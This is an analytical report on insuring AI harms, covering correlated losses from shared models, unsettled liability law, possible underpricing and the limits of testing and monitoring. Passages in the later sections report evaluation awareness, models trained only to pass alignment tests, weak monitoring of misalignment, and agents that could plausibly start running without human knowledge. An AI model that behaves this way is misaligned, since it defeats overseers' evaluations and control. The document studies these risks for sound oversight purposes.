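The causes of the earlier crises apply to some AI harms much more than to others. If a self-driving car hits a cyclist, the resulting claim would be familiar to any motor insurer, whereas a virus designed with AI could bankrupt many insurers at once. AI harms fall roughly into four kinds.

A single accident hurts one person or a few, as when a self-driving car runs a red light or a diagnostic tool misses a tumour. A repeated model error occurs when one flaw in a widely used model causes losses at many businesses. In a mass legal claim, thousands of people have the same complaint against one company, as authors did against Anthropic over pirated copies of their books. A catastrophe could follow if someone used a model to make a biological weapon, or if a developer lost control of an AI system that then attacked power grids.

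Mass legal claims and repeated model errors overlap. If hiring software wrongly rejects older applicants at hundreds of companies, the applicants might bring a mass legal claim against the software's maker. If they sue the employers instead, the employers' insurers have to pay for a repeated model error.

| Kind of harm | Correlation | Doctrinal uncertainty | Length of tail | Exposure to the cycle |
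|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single accidents | Low | Medium: the injuries are familiar, but who should pay may not be clear | Medium: serious injury claims take years | Medium: many ordinary policies include the risk at no charge |
| Repeated model errors | High among businesses that use a model for the same task | High: developer, software seller or deployer might be liable | Short if people notice the error, long if they do not | High: new sellers compete without a claims record |
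| Mass legal claims | High: one ruling can affect thousands of claims and several developers | High | Medium: suits often begin years after the conduct | Medium: developers need large limits, which are scarce in any market |
| Catastrophes | Extreme | High | Medium: damage is quick, but lawsuits are slow | Low for now, because insurers sell little cover |

These ratings are judgements, because most of these harms have hardly any claims record.

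### How shared models join losses

Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could not afford a mistake by an AI provider "that ends up as 1,000 or 10,000 losses", CSIS reports. If a developer updated a model and the new version started giving wrong answers about drug doses, clinics in different states, with different insurers, could all start making the same mistake that week.

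Leung and colleagues argue that a faulty model update is harder to insure against than a hurricane. A hurricane has an obvious external cause and its strength gives insurers some idea of the damage, but there is no comparable measure of severity for a faulty update. The researchers judged several AI risks against six insurability criteria adapted from Berliner's. Hallucination, where a model confidently produces false information, met all six. Dependence on a few underlying models failed three, because losses are not independent, the largest possible loss has no clear bound, and few buyers would pay a premium that covered it. But an update that makes a model hallucinate more often involves both risks, so an insurer can't safely cover hallucination without considering how many of its customers use the same model.

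When people check AI output, losses are less correlated, because some employees will catch a mistake that others miss. That protection weakens when AI agents buy, sell or send instructions by themselves. The broker Lockton has warned that autonomous transactions could change how insurers assess and price the risk (Snape, 2026, *AI agents are moving faster than human oversight*).

A flaw in a shared model may harm only some of the businesses that use it. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 businesses for up to $1 million each and charges each $5,000 a year, or $50 million in total. If 4,000 of them use the same model, a flaw could in theory cost the insurer $4 billion, or 80 years of premiums. But perhaps only 400 use the model for the task that the flaw affects. If only half of those use the faulty version before the developer withdraws it, and a quarter of that half face claims, the insurer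 receives 50 claims. At $300,000 each, they cost $15 million.

A quick repair works best when people notice the error soon. Customers complain about a broken chatbot within hours, but hiring software that slightly favours younger applicants could run for two years before anyone compares the results. Correcting it then would not help the people it had already rejected. If all 400 businesses in the example faced claims that reached their policy limits, the insurer would owe $400 million, or eight years of premiums.

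The variety of uses that keeps one flaw from affecting everyone also makes it harder for an insurer to work out what to charge each customer. The Geneva Association (2025) points out that insurers want pools of similar risks, and that generative AI has too many different uses for insurers to form such pools easily.

The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, a failure of ordinary software, was a partial test of how badly a shared failure could hurt insurers. Afroze (2026), in *When Algorithms Sail Without Owners*, puts the worldwide damage at about $10 billion. Even by the highest estimate, insurers bore only 15 per cent of that, and they hardly raised prices. Leung and colleagues accept that if a comparable failure by an AI provider caused widespread losses but little disruption to insurance, it would count against their view that correlation is the main obstacle. The outage is mildly reassuring,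 but its victims knew at once that something was wrong, so it is weak evidence about errors that stay hidden.

Insurers can protect themselves with policy limits. Leung and colleagues expect some to go further and cap or exclude losses from one AI provider's failure. This would keep the insurers solvent, but a deployer would lose cover for the event Kalinich described, and the people the deployer had harmed might not be compensated.

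Policy limits also cap insurers' losses from mass legal claims. If the owners of 500,000 books sue a developer that has $300 million of cover, its insurers owe at most $300 million, however many owners win. Losses are still correlated between developers, because several of them trained models on similar material and a single copyright ruling could lead to claims under all their policies.

The Geneva Association warns that generative AI failures may affect many lines of insurance at once. An attack on a power grid, for example, could lead to claims for damaged equipment, lost sales and injuries, as well as lawsuits against the AI developer. In such a catastrophe, an insurer could not rely on its other business to make up the loss.

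### Who is liable when AI causes harm

Policyholders and insurers do not yet know which rules courts will apply to AI. The Institute for Law & AI's *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) identifies four kinds of liability that matter most for insurance. Negligence law requires reasonable care to prevent foreseeable injuries. Products liability makes a commercial seller pay for injuries from a defective product, without proof of carelessness. A company that engages in an abnormally dangerous activity is liable for foreseeable harm even if it takes reasonable care. Employers are liable for wrongs their employees commit at work, a rule that lawyers may try to extend to AI agents.

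Legal scholars disagree about which liability rule suits AI. In Insurance Business' *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?*, Anat Lior described three camps. One would treat AI as a product, another would apply ordinary negligence, and the third would impose strict liability, which applies even when nobody was careless. Lior supports strict liability but says it is currently unpopular. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) cites scholarship that finds both fault-based and strict liability poorly suited to AI, partly because several companies may have helped build and run a system whose decisions nobody can fully explain.

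The choice of liability rule could change an insurer's costs several times over. Suppose a chatbot contributes to 100 injuries a year that cost $500,000 each. If claimants must prove carelessness, and ten succeed, the company owes $5 million. If they must prove only that the chatbot caused the injury, and 50 succeed, it owes $25 million.

Courts have only begun to answer these questions. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the company behind the Character A.I. chatbot app after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. The company argued that its chatbot could not be a defective product because it was software, not a physical object. According to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*, a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss the mother's strict liability claim on 21 May 2025.

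The decision was narrower than that title suggests. According to the National Law Review, the court treated the chatbot as a product because the complaint was about particular features of its design. The judge did not decide whether the design was defective or had caused the death. In July 2025 the court also denied the defendants' request to certify an early appeal, so a higher court did not promptly review the ruling.

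Courts may answer differently in other cases. In 2025 plaintiffs filed seven suits in California alleging that OpenAI had caused or contributed to users' suicides, according to George Mason University (2026). In the proceedings that now combine such cases, OpenAI has called ChatGPT a "software based service". If a court agrees, the product liability claims could fail. OpenAI has also asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss three suits over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. It argues that ChatGPT is not a product and that chatbots are not liable when criminals use factual information, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*.

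Courts also have to divide responsibility between the companies that make AI tools and those that use them. Afroze cites the 2024 decision in *Mobley v. Workday*, a discrimination case, to show that a company that builds hiring software can be directly liable if the software in effect makes the decisions. SafeRent Solutions, which sold software for screening tenants, paid $2.3 million to settle a discrimination suit even though landlords had the final say. These cases suggest that the seller of a specialised tool can't always leave liability with its customers. They do not establish what the developer of a general-purpose model would owe if another company built the tool on it.

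Until recently, courts often dismissed claims over harmful algorithms at an early stage. According to Henson's *Artificial Intelligence, Judicial Evolution, and Insurance*, they relied on the First Amendment and on Section 230, a federal law that shields websites from many claims over content posted by others. Henson considers recent decisions that allowed such cases to continue a turning point.

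The law could still expand or limit liability for AI harms. *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argues that the First Amendment protects what chatbots write. If courts agreed, most injury claims would probably fail. The judge in *Garcia* said only that she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. A bipartisan group of senators wants to make developers and users of advanced AI liable for its misuse, including cyberattacks by rogue agents, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. General liability insurers in the 1980s worried mostly that liability would grow. AI insurers face that risk too, but courts might also remove much of the liability they charged to cover.

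The American Law Institute, a private body whose summaries of the law often influence judges, is trying to reduce the confusion. In October 2024, it approved a project on civil liability for AI, led by law professor Mark Geistfeld. According to the institute's *Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, the project aims to identify principles "grounded in existing common-law tort doctrines".

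Ballard Spahr's *AI Liability Comes Into Focus* (2026) reports that the institute chose to write principles, instead of one of its usual restatements of the law, because there was little case law on AI to restate. Geistfeld compares the difficulty of proving that an AI system caused an injury to problems that courts already face in cases about drugs, toxic substances and malpractice. The institute's advisers met to discuss a draft in June 2026. Insurers cannot yet treat the drafts as a reliable forecast of how courts will rule, because courts will probably decide many cases before the institute finishes, and its principles will not bind them.

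### Old policies and late claims

Legal change did so much damage in the 1980s because it raised the cost of thousands of policies insurers had already sold. Companies that now sell affirmative AI cover know the law is unsettled. They can keep limits low, and if they use claims-made policies, they can change the price each year.

Insurers that sold silent cover are less able to adjust. An insurer that sold an occurrence policy to a chatbot company in 2024 cannot add an AI exclusion to it now, and may have to pay a claim in 2029 under whatever rules courts have adopted by then. Claims by children can arrive even later, because many states pause the deadline for suing until the child becomes an adult.

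These insurers would not bear all of the new liability. Henson notes that standard policies do not typically cover mental and emotional harm and define covered events narrowly. A suicide or a physical injury could still lead to a claim under a general liability policy, but a user's distress alone might not.

The tail also depends on how soon people discover the harm. A car crash is known immediately, though the lawsuit may last for years. A missed tumour might come to light only when the patient becomes seriously ill, as in ordinary malpractice. A company that loses money because of a faulty AI forecast should usually find out sooner. Asbestos diseases take 20 to 30 years to appear, but no known AI injury takes that long, so old AI policies are less likely to keep producing claims for decades.

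### Strict liability and victims' own insurance

Many legal scholars favour strict liability for companies that sell AI because AI's decisions are so hard to explain that injured people may be unable to prove negligence or a defect. Under strict liability, a company must pay for every injury its AI causes, so it has a reason to prevent those it can avoid cheaply.

In *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, Geistfeld (2026) argues that these scholars overlook the cost of insuring the same injury twice. Many victims already have health insurance that would pay for their treatment. Under strict liability, the company's liability insurance covers those costs as well, and the company raises its prices to pay the premium. Priest made a similar argument about the crisis of the 1980s.

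Suppose an AI product injures 100 people a year, and each needs $50,000 of treatment that health insurance would pay for. Strict liability makes the seller more careful, and injuries fall to 80. If liability insurance costs $1.80 for every dollar of treatment it covers, the product's buyers pay an extra $7.2 million a year. They gain from strict liability only if preventing each of the 20 injuries is worth more than $360,000. If strict liability prevents 40 injuries instead, that figure drops to $135,000.

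The example assumes that health insurance premiums stay the same. If health insurers could recover their costs from the seller, those premiums might fall and offset some of the price increase. The result also depends heavily on how many injuries strict liability prevents, and nobody has measured that for AI.

Supporters of strict liability can reply that health insurance pays victims without giving the developer any reason to prevent injuries. If opacity makes negligence almost impossible to prove, developers might pay for very few of the injuries they cause under a negligence rule. Geistfeld accepts that strict liability might reduce risk more than negligence would, but he thinks the benefit may not justify the extra insurance cost.

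His argument is strongest for accidents that mainly cause medical bills, especially when the victims chose to buy the product. It is weaker for bystanders, who did not choose the risk, and for people without health insurance. It has little force for defamation, discrimination or copyright infringement, because few people insure themselves against those losses. In a catastrophe, victims' own insurers might run out of money too, so some of the supposedly duplicated cover would not exist.

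### Could insurers be charging too little?

Leung and colleagues find that most businesses selling affirmative AI cover are managing general agents, specialist agencies that sell policies while insurers pay most of the claims. Like the heavily reinsured companies that Harrington and Danzon studied, these agencies have an incentive to charge too little.

Suppose an agency keeps 20 per cent of each premium, and the insurer's claims and other costs average $40,000 per policy. If the agency charges $50,000, it sells 100 policies and earns $1 million, and the insurer breaks even. If it charges $35,000, it sells 300 policies and earns $2.1 million, but the insurer loses $3.6 million. An insurer can reduce the temptation to underprice by tying the agency's pay to profits, though it may take years to learn what those profits are.

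No public evidence shows that AI agencies are underpricing, so any claim that they are is an inference. Some of the evidence on prices suggests that they are not. The lowest rate that insurers quoted to Trout for catastrophe cover was 6 per cent of the limit, and even at that rate the premiums would pay for a complete loss about once every 17 years, before expenses. The Geneva Association also says that uncertainty about generative AI leads to high premiums and low limits.

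Other signs suggest that competition is increasing. Armilla began selling AI liability cover in April 2025 and raised its maximum limit to $25 million in January 2026, too soon to have learned much from claims. The cyber insurer Coalition included AI cover in its basic policy from 2025, when cyber insurance prices were generally falling. In November 2026 another insurer, Cowbell, announced a separate policy for American businesses that use AI agents, according to Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026). Sellers can have good reasons to raise limits and widen cover, so these changes do not show that anyone is charging too little.

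Buyers may also push prices down. Neil Kessler, the chief executive of the insurance wholesaler CRC Specialty, says that businesses recognise the risk but must weigh it against their insurance budgets. Many of them may not buy until real losses occur (Snape, 2026, *It may take real losses to sell AI insurance*). A new seller that needs customers before then has a reason to offer a low price.

Insurers have little experience with AI losses. Leung and colleagues found that no seller of affirmative AI cover had published figures showing how its losses developed over time. In a companion study, they compared the available policies with 3,054 reported AI incidents from 2024 to 2026. Seven policies covered model drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as conditions change, although the database contained no incidents of it. Only three covered deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent problem. This mismatch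 suggests that public incident reports have had little influence on what insurers sell, although insurers may have good reasons to avoid covering frequent fraud, and companies may not report a model that slowly gets worse.

Harrington and Danzon's test would be better. If the fastest-growing AI insurers later have to raise their loss estimates the most, they probably charged too little. That evidence could arrive sooner than it did in the 1980s, because claims-made policies and short disputes over financial losses reveal mistakes quickly. Bodily injury claims will take longer.

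If underpricing caused losses, the insurers behind the agencies could withdraw quickly. Several agencies might then have to stop selling policies at the same time, much as American insurers had to cut back when European reinsurers retreated in 1984. The damage would be limited while specialist AI insurance remains small.

Ordinary policies could cause a larger problem, because general liability insurers do not charge for silent AI cover. Insurance Insider's *Is the market headed towards a second silent cyber problem with AI?* warns that this exposure is growing and that the methods insurers used to remove silent cyber may not work again. Unlike the price-cutting of the early 1980s, this underpricing does not require reckless newcomers, because established insurers can cause it by renewing old wording while their customers use more AI.

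### Will the market supply cover?

Kenneth Abraham blamed the 1984–86 crisis partly on insurers' inability to predict the law, but in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, Abraham and Sharkey (2026) predict that worries about insuring AI liability will prove exaggerated or unwarranted. Existing policies already provide silent cover, and Abraham and Sharkey expect affirmative cover to grow as cyber insurance did. That growth was impressive, but their figure of $16.6 billion for cyber insurance in the United States alone looks more like the size of the worldwide market. The NAIC's figure for American premiums was $7.1 billion in 2024.

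The Geneva Association is less confident that generative AI risks can be insured. Its report *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025) assessed them against Berliner's nine criteria for insurability and found that they clearly failed three: the largest possible loss, the average loss, and the difference between what insurers and buyers know. CSIS reports that the assessment found some difficulty with five other criteria and little with the remaining one. The Geneva Association calls such assessments inherently subjective and says that insurers might reasonably classify some of the risks differently.

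Treating all generative AI as one risk makes it look less insurable than many of its uses are. To illustrate the problem with average losses, CSIS compares Air Canada's loss of 812 Canadian dollars over a chatbot's mistake with Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement of a mass legal claim. Insurers would not normally put these losses in the same pool. They cannot price AI as a whole when losses vary this much, but they could still estimate the cost of mistakes by airline chatbots.

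The third failure is harder to solve by dividing the risk into categories, because a company usually knows more than its insurer about how it uses AI. A mid-2025 survey of 144 people in the Lloyd's market, cited by CSIS, found that insurers collected little information about companies' AI use when selling policies. In the Geneva Association's survey of buyers, companies that used generative AI heavily or had already suffered serious incidents were more interested in insurance, which Jia and colleagues see as a hint of adverse selection. However, an insurer that asks about past incidents and the amount of AI use can charge for both, so interest from risky companies becomes adverse selection only if they can hide the risk.

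Abraham and Sharkey are probably right about single accidents. The injuries are familiar, most are independent, and insurers already cover similar ones. In March 2026 the broker Marsh and a Lloyd's syndicate announced an insurance programme for autonomous vehicles on Uber. The Geneva Association itself considers traditional AI, which performs narrow tasks such as classifying data, relatively insurable. If courts adopt strict liability, cover for these accidents may become more expensive, but a higher expected cost does not by itself make a risk uninsurable.

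Both views are partly right about repeated model errors. Insurers can cover a deployer whose chatbot makes ordinary mistakes, provided the policy limits are moderate and not too many of the insurer's customers use the same model for the same task. The Geneva Association's concern about the largest possible loss applies when a flaw affects thousands of such customers. Leung and colleagues found no public product that covers losses accumulating across many insurers' customers in this way.

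Deployers already have some protection against mass legal claims. Copyright and other intellectual property infringement was one of the two risks covered by the most products in Leung and colleagues' study, and major developers promise to protect their customers against such claims. The Geneva Association's pessimism fits the developers better, because a single settlement can be several times larger than the cover they can get.

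The Geneva Association is right about catastrophes, on present evidence. The growth of cyber insurance is a poor guide to insuring them, because many cyber policies exclude state-sponsored attacks and even the largest cyber losses so far have been small compared with those from a pandemic. Private insurers covered nuclear accidents only up to a limit, and Congress had to decide who would pay beyond it. But Abraham and Sharkey's advice to consider each category of harm separately still holds. Businesses can still insure against fires and falls, even though ordinary property and liability policies have excluded nuclear accidents for decades.

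## Whether insurers could price and monitor AI safety

An insurer can profit from AI cover without making anyone safer. Malpractice and cyber insurers often profited this way, charging prices that took little account of how careful a customer was. To reward safety, an insurer needs a measurement that predicts losses, enough access to the customer to take it, the power to make customers act on the result, and savings that exceed the cost of the work. The insurers that checked New England's textile mills for sprinklers apparently had all four.

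### Do test results predict claims?

An insurer has to turn evidence such as benchmark scores, red-teaming results and certificates into an expected cost. A benchmark scores an AI model on a fixed set of tasks. In red-teaming, people or programs attack a system to make it misbehave. A certificate shows that a system passed a particular set of checks.

In Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage*, the insurance consultant Joerg Proeve writes that to price coverage using test results, an insurer must show that they are related first to how often claims occur, then to how much claims cost, and finally to how losses add up across all its customers. Proeve has seen no public demonstration of this. He quotes the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, which concluded in June 2026 that current evaluation methods "were not designed for underwriting and are not fit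 for that purpose".

AI risks are hard to price partly because a system with the same test score can cause very different losses in different uses. Suppose a chatbot answers 5 per cent of questions falsely, and a shop and a clinic each ask it a million questions a year. Each gets 50,000 false answers. If one in 10,000 of the shop's false answers harms a customer, and one in 100 of the clinic's harms a patient, the shop has 5 losses a year and the clinic has 500.

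A model may also behave better in a test than in use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation the possibility that "evaluation awareness", a model's ability to recognise a test, is more common than the company believes. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that developers report scores on tests of whether models behave as intended, but outsiders can hardly tell whether training has only taught the models to pass them.

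Claims data could show whether a certificate predicts losses, but only if an insurer has many customers. Suppose 1 per cent of businesses with certified AI systems face a claim each year, compared with 2 per cent of those without a certificate. An insurer with 500 customers in each group would expect 5 claims from the certified group and 10 from the other, a difference that could easily arise by chance. It would need about 2,300 customers in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference within a year.

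Even if certified companies clearly had fewer claims, the reason might be that careful companies are more likely to apply for certificates. Insurers could still use certificates to set prices, because certification would still predict claims. But requiring the remaining companies to get certified might not make them any safer.

Munich Re's performance guarantees avoid most of these problems because the test counts the same errors that the policy pays for. Other specialist insurers have to infer more. Armilla draws on more than 500 evaluations of AI systems, and Testudo uses records of AI lawsuits. Many technology companies can buy ordinary professional liability cover with an AI clause added, priced according to their revenue, staff numbers, industry and past claims.

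Trout considers the lack of past losses a distraction, since every new risk starts without them. He adds that insurers can stress-test a live AI system cheaply, which they could never do with a nuclear reactor, and that they already know what a copyright lawsuit costs. Cheap testing is an advantage because it lets insurers observe more of how models behave, but they would still need claims to learn which behaviour leads to expensive losses.

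### What a clean record can rule out

Insurers cannot wait for enough claims to estimate the risk of a catastrophe. Suppose ten advanced models each run for three years without causing a catastrophe, for a total of 30 model-years. If the true risk were 10 per cent per model-year, a clean record of that length would occur only about 4 per cent of the time. Under the statistical rule of three, *n* trials without an event rule out, at 95 per cent confidence, only risks above about 3/*n*, or 10 per cent per model-year in this example.

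Thirty model-years without a loss rule out only annual risks above about 10 per cent. A 10 per cent annual risk of a $10 billion loss has an expected cost of $1 billion a year for each model. A risk of 0.1 per cent, with an expected cost of $10 million a year, would also be consistent with this record. Ruling out risks above 1 per cent would take 300 model-years without a loss, and ruling out risks above 0.1 per cent would take 3,000.

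This calculation overstates how much the insurer can learn because it treats the model-years as independent and alike. Ten models may share training methods and safeguards, which would make their records partly redundant. Several uneventful years with older models are also weak evidence about a much more capable new one.

Scenario models are meant to fill the gap by dividing a catastrophe into steps. Suppose an insurer wants to estimate the risk that criminals use a developer's model to black out a large region. It might put the chance of a serious attempt this year at 30 per cent, the chance that the model's safeguards then fail at 20 per cent, the chance that the attackers get into the grid at 20 per cent, and the chance that the damage reaches $10 billion at 10 per cent. Multiplying these gives a 0.12 per cent chance of a $10 billion loss this year, or an expected cost of $12 million.

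The insurer can get evidence on some of these steps, for example by hiring people to attack the safeguards. But the errors in the estimates also multiply. If every estimate were three times too low, the risk would be 9.7 per cent and the expected cost $972 million, close to the limit from the rule of three. Errors in different directions would partly cancel out, but experts who underestimate one step may well underestimate the others.

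Scenarios may be more useful for finding precautions and limiting cover than for setting a price. Trout recommends exercises like those the American terrorism insurance programme already requires, because insurers can at least prepare for a danger once they have imagined it. Weil (2026) argues in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* that an insurer needs only a price at which it is willing to provide cover, with an extra charge where evidence is limited. Developers could then lower their premiums by making their systems easier to evaluate. But Weil concedes that the premium will not reflect the most extreme catastrophes, because the insurer could not pay for them either.

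### Models that change during the policy

Most business liability policies last a year, and AI models can change during that time. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, estimated that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025 (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

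Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before on an index that combines many benchmarks, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

At 1.9 times the earlier pace, a one-year policy spans about 23 months of progress at the earlier pace. To limit its exposure to a year's worth of such progress, an insurer would have to sell policies lasting just over six months. If it waited two years to judge from claims whether a test worked, the tested model would be out of date by nearly four years of progress at the earlier pace.

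Claims may not grow at the same rate as AI progress, because better models may make fewer mistakes on each task while customers trust them with tasks where mistakes cost more. The index measures neither effect, but it suggests that an insurer's evidence about a model could lose value within a single policy year. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

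Weil proposes insuring a developer's operations as a whole and reassessing the risk after major changes, such as a new training run, unexpected new abilities, or a decision to let anyone download a model. Workers' compensation insurers already do something similar when they charge an employer based on its estimated payroll and correct the premium at the end of the year.

This could work for developers, who know when they start a training run. A deployer may not find out that its supplier has changed the model until customers complain. The deployer's insurer would need notice from the developer, which may have no contract with that insurer and no reason to help.

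### What outsiders could establish

METR's work also shows how much an outsider can learn about a developer. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) examined Anthropic's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing unintended goals. METR's reviewers read the company's internal report but did not investigate further. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but it redacted nothing and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

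Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but they thought this was mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples missing from the public version, they thought Anthropic's monitoring looked weaker than the public evidence had suggested.

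An insurer would care about the reasons for the October review's conclusion as much as the conclusion itself. Good safeguards might still work next year, but protection that depends on models' limited abilities weakens as the models improve. A low premium based on that review could therefore become too low before the policy expired.

METR had much more access for its November assessment. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for over eleven weeks, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data. METR still considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace plausible. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

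Access to private documents can change an outsider's view. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but said the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.

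An insurer could sign a confidentiality agreement and read such evidence without publishing it, so redactions would hinder it less than they hinder the public. But more access would not necessarily let it set a price. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes an earlier study for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI provided access to their most capable internal models. The study concluded that AI agents inside these companies "plausibly" had the ability and motive to start running without human knowledge. To price that risk, an insurer would still have to decide what probability "plausibly" meant, such as 1 per cent or 20 per cent.

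In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the blogger SE Gyges (2026) doubts that METR is independent enough to supervise Anthropic. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. But it took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment, and its criticisms suggest some independence. The objection that METR lacks authority is harder to answer, because Anthropic can withdraw its access.

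Cotra, who works at METR, thinks it is too early to talk about verifying developers' safety claims, because the claims are too vague to prove or disprove. She wants outside investigators to produce new evidence and publish as much of it as they can, so that other scientists can judge both the developer and the investigators. Insurers would benefit too, though published evidence would also help their competitors.

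CSIS says insurers cannot see which models their customers deploy, what they use them for, or whether the safeguards those customers describe exist. A cyber insurer can scan a company's website from outside, but Proeve points out that a scan of a chatbot would not reveal which payments an AI agent can approve or which records it can change.

Customers and insurers also have reasons to avoid closer inspection. Customers worry that an insurer will use their data against them in a dispute over a claim. Insurers worry that they could be sued if they find a weakness and fail to act on it. Proeve, who learned of the insurers' concern while working for a cyber insurance agency, proposes putting an independent body, similar to a credit-rating agency, between insurers and customers.

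### Who chooses the auditor?

Weil also uses credit-rating agencies as an example of what can go wrong. Before the 2008 financial crisis, companies selling securities chose and paid the agencies that rated those securities, which gave the agencies a reason to be lenient. He expects the same problem with proposals such as the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress that would require the largest AI developers to hire licensed private auditors.

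Illinois will require annual independent audits of large AI developers from 2028, under a law signed in July 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require such audits. The audits could give insurers records they can compare from year to year, if insurers can read the detailed findings and auditors test safeguards instead of only checking paperwork. If developers choose and pay the auditors, Weil's objection also applies to these audits.

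Weil would require developers to buy liability insurance and make the insurer responsible for checking them. Auditors may gain customers by being lenient, but an insurer that is too lenient has to pay the resulting claims. His model is Underwriters Laboratories, the American product-testing organisation, which began in 1894 with the support of fire insurers who wanted honest assessments of electrical equipment. Manufacturers now pay for its tests, but Weil thinks the system still works because a product's buyers are usually the people it might injure. An AI-assisted cyberattack may instead hurt people who never used the model, so the developer's customers have less reason to demand safety.

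### The power to insist

An insurer can raise its price, demand precautions or refuse to renew, but these threats work only if the customer needs the policy. A developer as rich as Anthropic could do without most insurance cover, whereas many deployers need it to win business. Deployers can limit what an AI agent may do or require a person to approve large payments, but they cannot retrain the model. Unless the law requires insurance, insurers therefore have more influence over deployers than over the developers that could fix a flaw in the model.

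Compulsory insurance would give insurers more power over developers. Competition could weaken that power, since a developer that dislikes one insurer's conditions might find another with easier ones. This is less likely if few insurers are willing to sell the policy, but then one insurer's refusal could stop a developer from operating.

Insurers can also refuse to pay when a customer has broken the policy's conditions. But in liability insurance, if a small deployer ignores a required safeguard and injures someone, a refusal to pay could leave the injured person without compensation.

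### When monitoring pays for itself

Suppose an evaluation costs $100,000 and leads to changes that cut a customer's annual risk of a claim for the full policy limit from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent.

| Policy limit | Yearly saving in expected claims | Saving minus the cost of the evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $5,000 | −$95,000 |
| $20 million | $100,000 | $0 |
| $50 million | $250,000 | $150,000 |

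The evaluation pays for itself on a $50 million policy, but on a $1 million policy it costs ten times the expected claims. If the model changes so quickly that the insurer needs two evaluations a year, the policy limit at which evaluation breaks even rises from $20 million to $40 million. Specialist AI policies have maximum limits of $25 million to $50 million, so few customers would have enough coverage to justify a separate evaluation.

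Evaluating a model is more worthwhile for an insurer when many of its customers use that model. If 100 customers with $1 million policies use the same hiring software, one evaluation costs $1,000 per customer and saves $5,000 for each. Dependence on a few models makes AI losses correlated, but it also lets the insurer spread the cost of inspecting each model across more customers. However, the evaluation would miss mistakes that come from how each customer uses the software, and competing insurers could benefit from it without paying.

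An insurer gains far less than the public does from reducing the risk of a catastrophe. Halving a 1 per cent annual risk of a $10 billion loss is worth a total of $50 million a year to the people who might be harmed. An insurer whose policy pays at most $50 million saves only $250,000 a year in expected claims, so it has no financial reason to spend more than that on monitoring, even if another million dollars would prevent much more harm.

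### One company as standard-setter, certifier and seller

The AI insurance specialist AIUC wrote a safety standard called AIUC-1, tests AI systems against it with thousands of simulated attacks, and sells insurance for systems that pass. The insurer Beazley issues the policies. The first customer AIUC named publicly was ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices.

This arrangement could solve some practical problems. The tests give AIUC access to a company's system before it sells a policy, and a company that wants the certificate to reassure its own customers has a reason to fix what the tests find. AIUC can also spread the cost of developing the standard across the many companies it insures. If it also recorded which safeguards each system had when a claim occurred, it could gradually learn which parts of the standard predict losses.

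A company that earns money from both certifying applicants and selling them insurance has a reason to pass them. Suppose certification costs $50,000 and the certifier also earns a $20,000 commission on the insurance. Rejecting an applicant immediately costs the certifier $70,000. If a different company pays the claims, wrongly passing the applicant costs the certifier nothing until the insurer notices and ends the partnership. The certifier may also hesitate to admit that its standard failed to predict losses.

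Proeve objects that test results from the company selling the insurance are not independent. Weil's argument suggests the opposite concern, that an independent tester loses nothing when it is wrong. Both concerns would be weaker if AIUC's income fell when certified systems produced claims, and if someone else could check the test results. A public comparison of claims from certified and uncertified systems would be better evidence than either safeguard, though it would need thousands of customers.

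### Insurance or direct regulation?

Trout works for AIUC, but he did his research on insurance before joining the company and without its funding. In his two-step framework, he first asks whether something that an insurer might correct already makes companies too careless. He then asks whether the insurer would do enough to outweigh the carelessness that insurance itself encourages. He says the second answer depends on the customer, the type of risk, the insurer and the structure of the market.

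He finds many problems in advanced AI that insurers could help correct. Developers are racing for customers, and each pays the full cost of safety research that also helps its rivals. A disaster at one company would damage the reputation of all of them. Young companies tend to be overconfident. A developer may also be judgment-proof, meaning it can't pay the damages it owes, and so have too little reason to prevent the largest losses. Insurance would help less with small accidents that hurt a product's own buyers, who can already switch to a competitor.

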